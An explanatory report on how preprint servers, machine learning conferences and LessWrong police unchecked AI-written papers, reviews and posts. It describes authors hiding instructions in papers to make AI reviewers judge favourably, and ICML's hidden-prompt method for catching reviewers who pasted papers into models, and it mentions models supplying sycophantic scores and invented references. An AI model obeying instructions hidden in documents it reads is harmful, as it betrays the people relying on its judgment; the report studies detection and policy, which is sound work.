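In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich announced on X arXiv's penalty for authors who post a model's output without checking it (thread reproduced in FlowingData, 2026). He quoted the 2023 principle that authors are responsible for everything they sign, and said that arXiv had now "clarified our penalties". Tay points out that the announcement did not appear on any formal page of arXiv's site, so an author who read only the official rules could have missed it.

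The ban applies when there is "incontrovertible evidence" of unchecked AI output. Dietterich's examples in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) include invented references and a leftover chatbot offer to revise its 200-word summary.

arXiv needs two steps to impose the penalty. First, someone has to find the evidence. An algorithm identifies suspect papers, and readers can file a complaint about a paper that is already public. Then the chair of the relevant section has to confirm the case, according to The Next Web, and the authors can appeal.

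The penalty Dietterich announced was a one-year ban, after which arXiv would take an author's papers only if a reputable peer-reviewed venue had accepted them first. By July, arXiv had relaxed the peer-review requirement. Its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier that suspended authors can ask for reinstatement after the year and that arXiv requires peer review first only in some cases, depending on the reason for the suspension. It typically drops the requirement after three peer-reviewed papers.

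The ban normally applies to everyone listed on a paper, which gives a senior researcher a good reason to read what a student is about to submit. arXiv exempts anyone who was listed without their consent. It also would not suspend thousands of physicists because one member of their collaboration posted a bad paper. It would ask the collaboration to find and discipline the person responsible, and arXiv might also suspend that person.

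Anna Abalkina, who studies research fraud at the Free University of Berlin, welcomed the ban as a measure against paper mills, businesses that produce papers and sell authorship of them. Reese Richardson of Northwestern University doubted that arXiv could enforce it. Zhenyue Zhao and colleagues, including arXiv's founder, Paul Ginsparg, had found nearly 150,000 invented references in papers posted on four preprint servers in 2025. Their estimates imply that arXiv will receive thousands of papers with such references every year. Richardson told Times Higher Education that if arXiv pursues them all, staff will have to judge every case and answer every appeal, but if it pursues only a few, authors will have little reason to change.

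Selective enforcement may work better than Richardson fears, because checking references takes little effort. Suppose that arXiv punishes only one offending paper in fifty. Someone who posts ten such papers in a year still has about an 18% chance of a ban, and can avoid it by spending perhaps an hour on each paper looking up its references. Anyone who needs arXiv for their career has good reason to do so, but the threat of a ban matters much less to someone who bought a place on a single paper and never plans to submit another.

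But the ban may remove invented references from arXiv without improving the reasoning in its papers, because an author can look up the references without checking the argument. It is also unclear how often arXiv has imposed the ban. Sigurðsson described the procedure to CERN Courier in some detail, but the article doesn't give the number of suspensions.

### The cap of two papers a month

Submissions kept rising, and *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) gives the figures behind arXiv's next rule. Monthly submissions doubled over eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. That month's submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, more than one for every five submissions.

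arXiv's cap of two new papers a month took effect on 1 October 2026 and covers every subject. arXiv also limits each person to three active submissions at once and can ask a particular author to submit less. Moderators could already restrict prolific authors at their own discretion. Boboris explains that this used to be enough because anyone far above the usual rate stood out, but AI has made the usual rate unclear. arXiv calls the cap a "stopgap" while it improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI heavily.

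Dietterich, who by then chaired arXiv's editorial advisory council, also made an argument from fairness. He said a fairly small share of authors were submitting many poor papers and using up moderators' time, which could delay good papers by days or weeks. Gault reports that arXiv also complained about thin papers on narrow questions and authors who split one study into several papers. People did both long before ChatGPT, but a language model makes it much quicker to write up each part of a split study.

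The cap favours authors with colleagues, because a paper counts only against the person who submits it. telescoper (2026), who blogs about astronomy, expects large collaborations to get around the limit by taking turns to submit. Five co-authors could then post ten papers a month, while someone who works alone could post two. Revised versions have a separate limit of one a week, which begins after the fifth version.

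The biologist Prachee Avasthi (2026) made the fullest case against the cap, arguing that arXiv has tied the pace of published science to the time its volunteers can spare rather than to how much science people are doing. Researchers who use AI and automated laboratories can now go from a question to a result in days, so they will reach the limit first. They are often the people supporters of open science most want to share their work.

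Avasthi also thinks that the cap restricts the wrong authors. If a small share of authors causes the trouble, arXiv should restrict those authors. A paper mill can avoid the cap by rotating submitters, as easily as a collaboration can. The cap also restricts a student posting thesis chapters, or a laboratory that finishes three papers at once after two years of work. Rejected papers count towards the limit but papers withdrawn before they appear do not, so an author who is unsure of a paper has a reason to hold it back. Avasthi thinks this is the wrong incentive, since preprint servers exist partly for early, odd or negative results.

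The growth in submissions was uneven. Avasthi notes that arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in two years. (Gault gives the sixfold figure for all of computer science, which can't be right, because monthly submissions across arXiv rose by fewer than 20,000, too few for a field that large to have grown that much.) A cap on the AI category alone would not have affected most physicists and mathematicians, at least until people began submitting their AI papers to other categories.

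Avasthi would rather have arXiv use machines to sort the papers. Authors would attach a provenance record, such as raw data, code and version histories, and papers with good records would go through quickly. Software would check whether the statistics follow from the data and whether the methods support the claims. Honest researchers produce such records anyway, but faking them convincingly for thousands of empty papers would take a lot of work.

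Sigurðsson had already described the difficulty with this kind of plan. arXiv has plenty of possible tools, but testing one and building it into the system takes a lot of work, and the tool soon stops being useful because models improve and authors adapt. Avasthi's scheme also suits experimental papers best. A conceptual paper has no raw data to attach, only drafts, and a model can write those too. A cap is crude, but it takes almost no work to apply and nobody has to decide who wrote what.

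Submissions to arXiv kept rising in the first month of its author cap. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 papers in October, about 4% more than in September. The total might have been higher without the cap, and one month is too short to show whether the cap reduces submissions. But since nobody may submit more than two papers, at least 21,000 different people must have submitted papers in October. arXiv's growth must therefore depend largely on how many people submit, which the cap does not limit. The cap could still help moderators if the few authors it restricts were sending the worst papers, and a fall in support tickets or rejections would be the best evidence of that.

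### SocArXiv's list of permitted uses

SocArXiv has been stricter. In November 2025 it stopped taking new papers on AI for about three months, apart from some empirical studies of AI in society. Its director, Philip Cohen, writes that the pause was meant to relieve moderators, encourage authors who write about AI to publish elsewhere, and give the server time to draft a policy. Unlike arXiv's rules, the pause excluded an entire topic, so authors could not post a paper on AI models even if they had written it carefully and without AI help.

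The policy, dated 8 March 2026, lists what authors may and may not do with a model. If they disclose it, they may use one for translation, copy-editing, formatting, dictation and data analysis. They may also use one to search the literature and develop ideas, provided that the paper reports original research and they vouch for having supervised the model closely. They may not:

- use generated text verbatim, including whole paragraphs or sections;
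- invent data on human subjects, including simulated respondents;
- treat a model as a co-author, or "interview" it as if it were a person;
- submit output they have not fully reviewed, which includes confirming that the sources they cite exist and support the text.

SocArXiv also refuses superficial theoretical syntheses and technical assessments in which a language model evaluates AI systems, whether or not the author used AI to write the paper. Read literally, the second exclusion would cover the many alignment studies in which one model grades another's answers.

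Moderators also have a list of warning signs that includes grand theories with fanciful equations, "proposed frameworks" that barely engage with earlier work, many short sections full of bullet points, and claims that nobody could test. These signs probably fit many bad machine-written papers, but they also fit some honest conceptual work on alignment, where people propose frameworks they often can't test yet. SocArXiv makes some exceptions for peer-reviewed papers and on appeal.

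SocArXiv's moderators use their own judgment and, Cohen writes, "will not defer to automated systems". One reason is that SocArXiv expects developers to train models on its policy, and those models may then produce papers that satisfy the letter of every rule. The drawback is that honest authors can't be sure in advance whether their papers will pass.

### bioRxiv and medRxiv

openRxiv, the organisation that runs bioRxiv for biology and medRxiv for medicine, published its principles on 20 October 2026. In openRxiv's *How we’re approaching AI at bioRxiv and medRxiv* (2026), the stated aim is to turn away papers that fail existing standards, without penalising AI use itself. Authors may use models in any part of the research, but they must review the work, stand behind it and contribute to its interpretation.

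If screening shows that authors did not review generated material critically, staff may examine the paper further or decline it. Signs of this include many invented references, or a discussion or conclusion written entirely by a model. openRxiv also reserves the right to limit how often particular authors submit, which is closer to what Avasthi wanted than arXiv's cap for everyone. Staff use automated tools but make every decision themselves, and authors can appeal.

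The three servers differ most over a paper that a model wrote entirely and the author then checked line by line. arXiv accepts it if the author reports the AI use and the paper meets its usual standards. SocArXiv rejects it because it contains verbatim model output. bioRxiv could treat the generated conclusion as a sign that the author reviewed the paper poorly, and the author might have to persuade staff otherwise.

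openRxiv can afford a gentler approach for now, because its servers "are yet to see the kind of deluge" that others have. Its principles are therefore no evidence that an overloaded server could manage without a cap. They are stricter than arXiv's rules in one respect, however. Every author must be a verifiable human being with an affiliation to an organisation that openRxiv can contact about alleged misconduct. This gives the server someone to complain to, which Wikipedia's editors lacked when they dealt with TomWikiAssist. If arXiv adopted the same condition, independent alignment researchers with no institution to name could no longer post there, even with an endorsement.

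## How have machine learning conferences enforced their rules on papers and reviews?

Machine learning conferences do most of what journals do in other fields. Specialists review full papers, and the big conferences accept about a quarter of them. The organisers have to watch the reviewers as well as the authors, since a chatbot can produce a plausible review as easily as a plausible paper. Many reviewers have a paper of their own awaiting a decision, so the organisers, unlike arXiv, can penalise them by desk-rejecting it, which means refusing it without peer review or before the review is finished. In 2026 they used this penalty mostly where they had evidence that was hard to dispute.

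### ICLR 2026 and the 21% figure

For its 2026 meeting, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) required authors and reviewers to disclose any use of an LLM and held them responsible for whatever it produced. A model could produce an entire piece of research as long as a human author took responsibility for it. A reviewer who had a model write a whole review would be responsible for its errors, and might also have broken confidentiality by showing the model an unpublished paper. If authors hid an instruction in their paper telling any model to review it favourably, ICLR would treat that as attempted collusion.

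ICLR publishes its reviews, so outsiders could look for machine-written ones. After authors complained about reviews they had received, one researcher offered a bounty for a systematic analysis. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, took up the offer on behalf of the company that makes the Pangram detector. The detector labelled 15,899 of about 75,800 reviews (21%) as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half.

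As a control, Emi ran the same detector on ICLR's 2022 reviews, and it labelled none of them fully generated. The company was testing its own product, but the result is still good evidence that the detector rarely mistakes an ordinary human review for a generated one. The control didn't test the detector on reviews that a person wrote and a model then polished, because hardly any existed in 2022. Detectors classify some polished reviews as generated, and ICLR allowed polishing if the reviewer disclosed it. The 21% is therefore a reasonable estimate of how many reviews were largely worded by a model, but not of how many reviewers broke the rules.

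ICLR responded in November 2025, while authors and reviewers were still discussing the papers. The organisers said they would use detectors to find suspicious papers and reviews. They would act only if an area chair (a senior researcher who oversees reviews for a batch of papers) or the chair's supervisor found concrete evidence, such as false claims or invented references. They also warned that reviewers who had posted very poor reviews could have their own papers rejected.

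ICLR's organisers were milder with reviewers. According to the retrospective ICLR published in March 2026, they ran two detectors on every review and told the area chair only when both labelled a review entirely generated. Requiring agreement reduces false alarms but misses more generated reviews. Area chairs then weighed the flag as one sign of low quality, much as they would an unusually short review. Reviewers whom area chairs repeatedly flagged for low quality will lose their place in the reviewing pool. The retrospective gives no count of these reviewers and does not mention rejecting anyone's paper over a bad review.

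ICLR's approach makes sense because it did not object to sound judgments written in a model's words, so a detector could only suggest which reviews to read more carefully. But area chairs, who were already busy, still had the hard task of deciding whether a fluent review was any good.

### Checking for invented references

ICLR was much tougher on papers that cited nonexistent works. Its software extracted the references from each submission and looked them up in several bibliographic databases and on the web. The software raised many false alarms. For example, it would flag a real paper with a non-English title if the submission cited it under an English translation of that title.

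The number of references makes false alarms a serious problem. If each of ICLR's 19,525 submissions cited 50 works, the software would check nearly a million references, and an error rate of 0.1% would produce almost a thousand false alarms. Area chairs therefore checked the flagged references, and the program chairs, who run the conference's reviewing, then checked all of them again. At least three people examined each flagged paper. ICLR desk-rejected every paper with a confirmed invented reference and let the authors appeal.

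ICLR desk-rejected 779 papers in all, about 4% of submissions, for procedural and content violations of every kind. It has said only that the reference check "partially explains" why the total was higher than in earlier years, so the figure is not a count of papers with invented references, or even of machine-written papers.

ACL, the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, ran a similar check much later in the process. Its reviewers had already found many invented references, which led to desk rejections. During final checks on papers it had accepted for 2026, ACL found more than 100 that cited non-existent works. Software flagged the citations, and senior organisers confirmed that the works did not exist. ACL withdrew all these acceptances, although it knew that some authors had probably booked travel.

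After a meeting with the association's executive, ACL later added to its statement that the affected papers "must go through the normal resubmission process". This softens the penalty, because authors can resubmit like anyone else whose paper was rejected. But correcting the bibliography will not get a paper back into the 2026 conference, even though reviewers had already judged the research good enough.

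ACL applied its rule on fabricated citations "whether human-authored or LLM-generated", so nobody had to prove that a model had invented a citation. An accused author could answer the charge by producing the cited work. Like arXiv with its one-year ban, ACL punished carelessness rather than the use of a model.

It is harder to say whether one bad reference should get a paper rejected. An invented citation in a list of related work may have no bearing on the experiments, and reviewers who recommended acceptance presumably judged the paper on those. But Dietterich's reason for arXiv's ban, that unchecked output makes the rest of a paper untrustworthy, applies especially to experimental papers, because readers have to trust that the authors ran the code they describe and copied the numbers correctly.

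NeurIPS, another of the largest machine learning conferences, had faced the same choice a few months earlier and hesitated. *Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026) recounts that an independent analysis found invented references in at least 53 papers accepted for the 2025 meeting, and that the NeurIPS board answered that it was "actively monitoring developments". The problem was also growing in computational linguistics. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) examined every paper from three of that field's conferences in 2024 and 2025 and found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented citation, half of them from the most recent conference.

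### ICML's hidden marks

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) banned reviewers from using LLMs in 2025. For 2026, it surveyed past reviewers, found them divided, and adopted two policies. Policy A banned LLMs entirely. Policy B let reviewers use one to understand a paper, explore related work and polish a review, but not to find strengths and weaknesses or draft the review. Authors could insist on Policy A for their paper if they were willing to follow it as reviewers, and they did so for 29% of main-track papers. Position papers had a separate group of reviewers, who could not use LLMs.

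The organisers then tested whether reviewers under Policy A kept to it. In each paper's PDF, they put an instruction that a language model would read but a person would not see, telling the model to include two particular phrases in its review. They chose the phrases at random for each paper from a dictionary of 170,000, and later searched the reviews for them. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues explain in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that they based the method on *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and Lakkaraju, 2025).

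A person is extremely unlikely to use both phrases by coincidence. A dictionary of *N* phrases contains *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, which is about 14.4 billion for 170,000 phrases. If a review happens to contain two phrases from the dictionary, the chance that they are the pair chosen for that paper is about one in 14.4 billion.

A long review might contain more of the phrases. If it had eight, it would contain 28 pairs, and its chance of a false match would rise to about one in 500 million. Even if all of the roughly 53,000 reviews under Policy A had eight phrases, the chance of any false match among them would be about one in 10,000, which is the same figure the organisers calculated.

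These odds come from the organisers' random draw, so they don't depend on any assumption about how people write. Someone whose natural style resembles a chatbot's therefore runs no extra risk of being wrongly flagged, which is the method's great advantage over a detector. The main innocent explanation left for a match was that the reviewer had noticed the instruction and mentioned it in the review, so a person checked every match.

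The organisers confirmed 795 flagged reviews, about 1% of all reviews, by 506 reviewers. Of these reviewers, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, meaning authors who had to review other people's papers in return for having their own considered. ICML desk-rejected their 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions. The first version of the announcement wrongly linked the 497 papers to all 506 reviewers, and the organisers corrected it on 26 March 2026. The other 108 reviewers had no active submission that depended on their reviewing, so ICML removed their flagged reviews but rejected no papers. ICML also removed 51 people from the reviewing pool because more than half of their reviews contained the phrases.

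Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the method may find only "the most egregious and careless" cases, in which a reviewer gave the PDF to a model and copied its output into the review. Other evidence suggests that they missed most violations. The 506 reviewers caught were just under 5% of the roughly 11,000 people who reviewed under Policy A. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports an anonymous survey from July 2026, after the reviewing had ended, in which 22.5% of those who said they had reviewed under Policy A admitted using an LLM. The organisers had not invited anyone they had already caught. Only a small fraction of reviewers replied, and they were unusually diligent, so the true rate could be quite different.

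The same search found the phrases in about 2.9% of reviews under Policy B, and ICML took no action over them. A match shows that a model read the paper, which Policy B allowed, but not whether the model also supplied the criticisms. Hidden marks therefore work far better for enforcing a total ban than for enforcing a rule that allows only some uses.

They also work only on people who receive a document from the organisers. A forum can't use them to find out whether an author used a model to write a post, because the author sends the text to the forum and the forum sends nothing it could mark.

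### Was it fair to reject the co-authors' papers?

Some scientists objected to the hidden instructions themselves, as the title of The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* indicates. But Nihar Shah, ICML's scientific integrity chair, told the magazine that he had seen "overwhelming support" for the method from researchers tired of pasted reviews. ICML's instruction only asked for two harmless phrases and, unlike the instructions some authors hid in their papers, was not meant to change the verdict. It is therefore not inconsistent for one conference to condemn those authors while another hides its own instructions.

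ICML's penalty of rejecting a reviewer's own paper is harder to defend, because it also punished co-authors who had broken no rule. A doctoral student could lose their main publication of the year because a colleague had pasted a review from a chatbot.

The organisers answered that reviewers had accepted the rule in advance. Every reviewer under Policy A had agreed not to use LLMs, and ICML had not assigned Policy A to anyone who strongly preferred Policy B. ICML had also warned in the published policy that reviewers who violated it could have their own submissions rejected.

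This is a good answer to the reviewer but a weaker one to the co-author. ICML told only the reviewer which policy the reviewer had to follow. It also forbids reviewers to share papers under review without permission, so a careful co-author had no proper way to check the reviews. arXiv's ban also covers everyone listed on a paper, but all of them could have read the paper before it was submitted.

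A better defence is that each paper takes up several reviewers' time, so submitting one carries an obligation to review in return. If the person who was supposed to supply the reviews pasted in a chatbot's output, that obligation has not been met, whoever else worked on the paper. Even so, ICML could have required the authors to find a replacement reviewer, or banned the offender from submitting the following year. A ban would have mainly affected the person responsible, though it might have deterred fewer people than the immediate loss of a paper.

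The enforcement also burdened people outside the flagged reviewers' teams. After ICML deleted the 795 reviews, area chairs had to find replacements at short notice, and the organisers expected some of the reviewers whose papers they had rejected to stop responding. Briefly's *Major conference catches illicit AI use* quotes a critic who predicted that reviewers would avoid any option that banned AI.

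### Did the ban change the reviews?

ICML had built an experiment into its two policies. Among the 16,877 papers whose authors allowed either one, the organisers moved a random 10% to Policy A and left the rest under Policy B. Kim and colleagues compared the results:

| Average per paper | Policy A (no LLM use) | Policy B (limited use) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Score, from 1 to 6 | 3.31 | 3.32 |
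| Reviewer's confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Length of review, in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |
| Area chair's rating of the review, from −2.5 to 2.5 | −0.05 | 0.03 |

The policies made almost no difference to which papers ICML accepted. Reviews under Policy B were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated them very slightly higher, but half of that difference in ratings disappeared when Kim and colleagues adjusted for length. They also randomly assigned 1,920 willing reviewers to one policy or the other and compared reviews on 940 papers that had reviews from both groups. The Policy B reviews were again a little longer, but the area chairs' ratings did not differ.

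This experiment tested the effect of the rule more directly than the effect of AI use, because so many reviewers ignored the rule. Pangram classified 48% of a sample of reviews by people randomly assigned to Policy A, the ban, as human-written, compared with 35% for Policy B. If those figures are right, the ban changed how about one in eight reviews was written. Even if using a model made those reviews much better or worse, the difference between the two groups' averages would be only about an eighth as large.

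Emi had reported that ICLR reviews with more AI involvement gave papers higher scores, and inferred that reviewers were deferring to sycophantic models. But in the ICML experiment, a policy that led to more AI use did not raise scores. Perhaps reviewers who rely on AI are more generous anyway, or perhaps only fully AI-generated reviews are too generous, and both ICML policies prohibited those.

Reviewers broke the permissive rule even more often than the ban. Of those who said they had reviewed under Policy B, 36.5% admitted at least one use that it explicitly prohibited. About a quarter had asked a model to brainstorm feedback or questions, and 16% had used one to draft an outline or part of a review. Many blamed their workload or said they were unsure what was allowed. Someone who is allowed to ask a model to explain a proof will probably also ask it whether the proof is right.

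Kim and colleagues conclude that conferences may do better with clear guidance and incentives than with strict rules they cannot enforce. But most reviewers under the ban said they had obeyed it, and 62% of all reviewers who had not used a model gave the policy as a reason. A ban can evidently change what honest people do even when the organisers catch few of the people who break it. ICML's results show little sign that this improved the reviews, at least by the measures it used.

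### The rules for 2027

For its 2027 meeting, ICLR again allows reviewers to use AI, but it no longer relies on a simple declaration. Its *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires anyone who uses a model to generate or edit any part of a review to also submit their original assessment, written without AI, and their exchanges with the model. Authors will not see this material, but senior organisers may. If the final review differs substantially from the original assessment, or if the reviewer used AI to write that assessment, ICLR will treat it as misrepresentation and may reject all of the reviewer's papers or restrict their future submissions.

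This is a provenance record for reviews. It addresses whether the judgment came from the reviewer, which neither a detector nor a hidden mark could determine, though a dishonest reviewer can still invent the original assessment. The paperwork gives honest reviewers a reason not to use the model, and the policy suggests that they submit their unedited text instead.

ICLR authors must now include a section on AI use in every paper. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires them to disclose whether a model helped develop a conceptual framework, refine a hypothesis, prove a mathematical claim or interpret results. Disclosure is only "recommended" if the model drafted parts of the paper. LessWrong's rule is almost the opposite, requiring a label on a model's wording but not on its ideas. ICLR's policy seems more informative for conceptual work because readers learn whether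 a model supplied part of the argument, though they have to take the author's word for it.

ICLR also limits each author to 20 papers, only one of which may have no author qualified to review. Qualifying generally requires having published at a major machine learning venue. If people exceed their quota, the organisers reject their papers at random until they are within it. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for ACL and related conferences, also caps each author at 20 papers, with no more than five as first author. In 2026, ICML addressed the splitting of one study into many papers by requiring authors to cite and discuss their own related submissions as if they were earlier work.

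The 20-paper cap affects hardly anyone, since ICLR found that fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded it in 2026. The limit on newcomers matters more, because about a fifth of the 2026 submissions had no author on the reviewing committee. ICLR desk-rejected a quarter of these and accepted the rest at about half the rate of other papers, but described many of them as excellent. The limit still lets each newcomer submit their best paper, which is gentler than arXiv's endorsement requirement. ICLR acknowledges that the limit also gives newcomers a reason to add an established researcher as a co-author who did none of the work.

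NeurIPS is testing whether organisers should supply the AI themselves. Its 2026 experiment randomly assigned participating reviewers to work unaided or with a model built into the reviewing site, with either minimal or more structured guidance. Many of ICML's reviewers had asked for something like this. A conference can record what reviewers ask its own model, but it cannot see what they do outside the site.

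Despite the new limits, Hiemstra (2026) put submissions to ICLR 2027 at 60,000, about three times the 2026 total. At that size, a check that sends only 4% of papers to human readers would still give them more than 2,000 to examine. ICLR scheduled reviews for release on 5 November and final decisions for 16 December 2026, so the organisers are now applying the new rules for the first time.

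## How do LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the EA Forum handle machine-written posts?

A forum has fewer ways to enforce a rule than a conference does. A conference can desk-reject an offender's paper, and its reviewers spend hours on each submission. On a forum, moderators spend a few minutes on a newcomer's post, and readers vote on whatever gets through. LessWrong now rejects most unlabeled machine-written posts, while the EA Forum publishes many of them and adds the label itself.

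### Forty minutes for 2,000 words

LessWrong published its initial policy, *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, in March 2025. First-time writers could not use any AI text. Established users could have a model help them write if they added significant value and vouched for everything in the result. As a rough guide, they were to spend at least one minute per 50 words, or 40 minutes on a 2,000-word post. Authors also had to leave out anything they had not verified or did not understand, and avoid the stock style of an AI assistant.

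Moderators could see a post's style, but not how long the author had spent on it or what the author understood. A year later, in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, they admitted that the clause on style had made the policy "a de-facto ban on LLM use". They had enforced it fairly consistently on new users and "very inconsistently" on existing ones.

Readers did not always agree with the moderators about quality. One user, who estimated that Claude did 40–50% of their thinking, compared two of their comments in the same discussion. The comment written with Claude's help had 13 upvotes, and the one written alone had 1. A moderator replied that the comment written alone was better and that the other might have earned a warning. Two comments are weak evidence, but they show why the moderators did not want to leave the matter to votes.

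They also refused to make exceptions for people with ADHD or people writing in a second language. They argued that the reason for using a model doesn't change the quality of the result, and that they had no time to investigate each author's reasons. When a non-native speaker objected, a moderator answered that such writers were no worse off than before language models existed. This overlooks the risk that a moderator might now suspect a careful, slightly stiff English essay of being machine-written, which nobody did in 2021.

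### How many posts does LessWrong reject?

Since 2023, LessWrong has published the posts and comments it rejects, usually with a reason. *[New] Rejected Content Section* explains that anyone can search the log for good work the moderators rejected by mistake. An author who disagrees can message the team, raise the case in an open thread or write a post about it. arXiv offers less than this, since it would not share data on rejected papers even with researchers.

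The counts are patchy. In March 2025 a moderator put the number of LLM-written posts at four or five a day. A few months later Raemon, also a moderator, reported in *Raemon's Shortform* that 10 to 20 new users a day were sending in posts about having discovered an "emergent, recursive process" while talking to a chatbot. A colleague soon corrected the figure with a table showing about eight a day over the previous month, up from less than one. Comments added another 80 that month. Chatbots may have contributed to the increase by recommending the site. A reader spent 20 minutes asking several of them where to publish such material, and every one suggested LessWrong.

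A commenter who searched the log in early 2026 arrived at a much lower figure. They found about 12 posts that moderators had rejected by hand for LLM writing in six months, compared with 507 posts accepted in February alone, and concluded that such rejections amounted to under 1%. But the commenter acknowledged that software makes most of the rejections, so this count covers only a small part of them. If the earlier rate of eight a day still held in February, LessWrong rejected about 224 machine-written posts that month, or roughly three for every seven posts it accepted.

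The posts were also getting harder to judge. Eight months after the first report, Raemon was seeing fewer stories about awakened chatbots and more accounts of machine learning experiments run with ChatGPT over several months. The writers often said that they had a degree in another field and had made a good-faith effort to check the work. Their posts sounded plausible but usually didn't explain why the experiment should be interesting, and the moderators disagreed about whether a couple of them were legitimate. Moderators have to know the field to reject a dull experiment on a model's internals, which makes it harder than rejecting a story about a conscious chatbot, which takes seconds.

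### The rule of March 2026

LessWrong's current rule covers a model's wording but not its ideas. It counts text that a model wrote and a person then revised as LLM output, along with the substantially edited text mentioned in the opening section. Facts, arguments and examples that an author developed with a model's help do not count if the author writes them up in their own words. Adopting a useful term the model suggested meets that condition, but copying whole phrases does not. The rule also exempts code.

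Authors must put LLM output either in a content block, which has a header naming the model, or in a labelled collapsible section. The site's detector ignores text inside the blocks. The software rejects a post if the rest of its text scores above a threshold, which the moderators have lowered. This now applies to established users as well as new ones.

Newcomers face a higher bar. A first post that consists mostly of content blocks is "pretty unlikely" to be approved, and the notices moderators send are stricter still. An 18-year-old engineering student submitted *created a new ethical framework*, saying that the ideas were the student's own, that models including Claude had done the writing, and that the framework had survived "stress tests" by Gemini, Claude and GPT. The rejection notice ruled out work that was LLM-generated, heavily assisted, co-written "or otherwise reliant" on a model.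 Read literally, those last words cover ideas as well as wording, so a newcomer could be rejected for a post that an established user could publish without a label.

One critic called the new policy a blanket ban on substantial LLM use. A moderator replied that it was almost strictly more permissive than the old one. The moderator is right about the written rules, because established authors can now publish any amount of machine text inside blocks. But some of those authors had been posting unlabelled machine text while nobody enforced the old rule against them, so for them the new policy is stricter in practice.

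The labelling rule does not address bad research that is well written. LessWrong's moderators had curated (selected for promotion) a post on solar storms whose author had used language models in the research. One reader, Jeffrey Heninger, showed it to an expert and reported that "the plasma physics in this post is mostly wrong". A moderator who had defended the post then conceded that it contained more errors than they would have wanted, but still thought that the main thesis held up and that complaints about the use of LLMs missed the point. An author who did the same research today but wrote the post without a model would not have to label it. One commenter on the policy wanted authors instead to flag unchecked facts that came from a model, whoever wrote the sentences.

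Many readers also failed to notice the blocks. LessWrong marked them with a small header and a different font, and several people thought only the first paragraph of the demonstration block was machine text. One nearly complained that the announcement broke its own rule. A moderator explained that the design was meant to let curious readers find out where a passage came from. A more obtrusive design would alert more readers, but the moderator said it would discourage authors from using the blocks at all.

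### Is text from a model testimony?

LessWrong's moderators drew much of their reasoning from TsviBT's *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025). The essay begins with two people who publish identical texts after different thought processes. TsviBT argues that readers shouldn't treat the texts identically, even though they see only the words, because they want access to the thinking behind them. They want to ask what the author considered and discarded, and to see the author's view develop over later posts. TsviBT argues that text from a model, as of 2025, has no such thinking behind it, so nobody should share it as if a person had written it.

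Part of the argument is about how people decide what to trust. Someone who asserts a claim stakes some reputation on it, and other people remember whether it was right. They come to trust one person on mathematics and another on handling emotions. They also need to trace claims to their source. Suppose David wants to exclude Alice from a group because Bob calls her a cheat and Carol calls her a liar. If Bob and Carol both got this from Eve, David has only one witness. Claims in model-written text are very hard to trace because the model blends unnamed sources into something that sounds like a consensus.

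The essay's most disputed premise is that models lack the relevant kind of thought. One commenter said that talking to them contradicted it. LessWrong's moderators avoid the dispute because, for their purposes, it is enough that someone or something other than the named author produced the words. On that basis, the argument applies equally to human ghostwriters. Another commenter accepted this and said that ghostwriting had caused little trouble only because it cost much more than using a model.

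People can also testify in words that someone else chose. A lawyer may draft a witness statement, and a witness who reads and signs it is responsible for every line. An author could do the same with a model's draft. TsviBT partly allows for this, writing that an author who thinks hard about such text will usually change a lot of it, and that the objection weakens the more the author changes. The objection then depends on how carefully people read before they sign, rather than on what testimony is. TsviBT is probably right that most people don't read carefully enough, but that is no reason to discount the work of someone who does.

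A curated post by Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, left readers unable to tell from the text alone whether a model had invented its personal details. Claude Opus 4.1 had produced the text from a draft, and Shlegeris had then edited it substantially. The post included first-person lines about being a teenager with unsupervised internet access, and a reader pointed out that such lines lose their value if a model made them up. Shlegeris settled the question by publishing the original draft, which contained the two passages word for word.

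The same reader gave two examples to show that the argument depends on a text's purpose. One is a post consisting of a 2,000-digit number that refutes the Collatz conjecture, a claim about whole numbers that a single counterexample would disprove. The other is a post collecting Vietnam veterans' first-person accounts of human rights abuses. If a machine turned out to have written both, the number would be as valuable as before, but the accounts would be worthless. Alignment posts fall between the two. A reader can check whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but has to take the author's word that a premise matches their experience of training models, or that they looked for counterexamples and found none.

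TsviBT also argues against posting a model's text in three cases. If it contains something surprising that the poster hasn't investigated, they shouldn't post it, which is hard to argue with. If they have investigated it, TsviBT says they can write something better themselves, but this is false for some people, such as a careful researcher who writes English slowly and badly. If nothing in it is surprising, TsviBT sees little reason to post it, but a post may need background explanations that contain nothing new. One sceptic of machine writing said they might use a content block only for such explanations, much as they might quote a textbook.

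Under one of Raemon's posts, Dagon argued that LessWrong should grade the quality of posts instead of asking whether AI wrote them, and added a version of the same comment by Claude Opus 4.6, made in about a tenth of the time. Raemon found the original more interesting because it described the difficulty in ways that helped with thinking about it, while Claude's version called for a signal of quality without suggesting how to get one. Dagon reread Claude's version, agreed that it was bad, and gave up the original position, at least for now. The readers knew which version was which, so their expectations may have influenced them, although Dagon had read Claude's version before posting it and thought it good enough to post.

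If the testimony argument works, it justifies labels and the rejection of machine-written text that someone passes off as their own. It does not justify turning away a newcomer who labels everything honestly. The moderators need a different reason to do that, namely that most such posts are bad and take too long to check.

### Neel Nanda's objection

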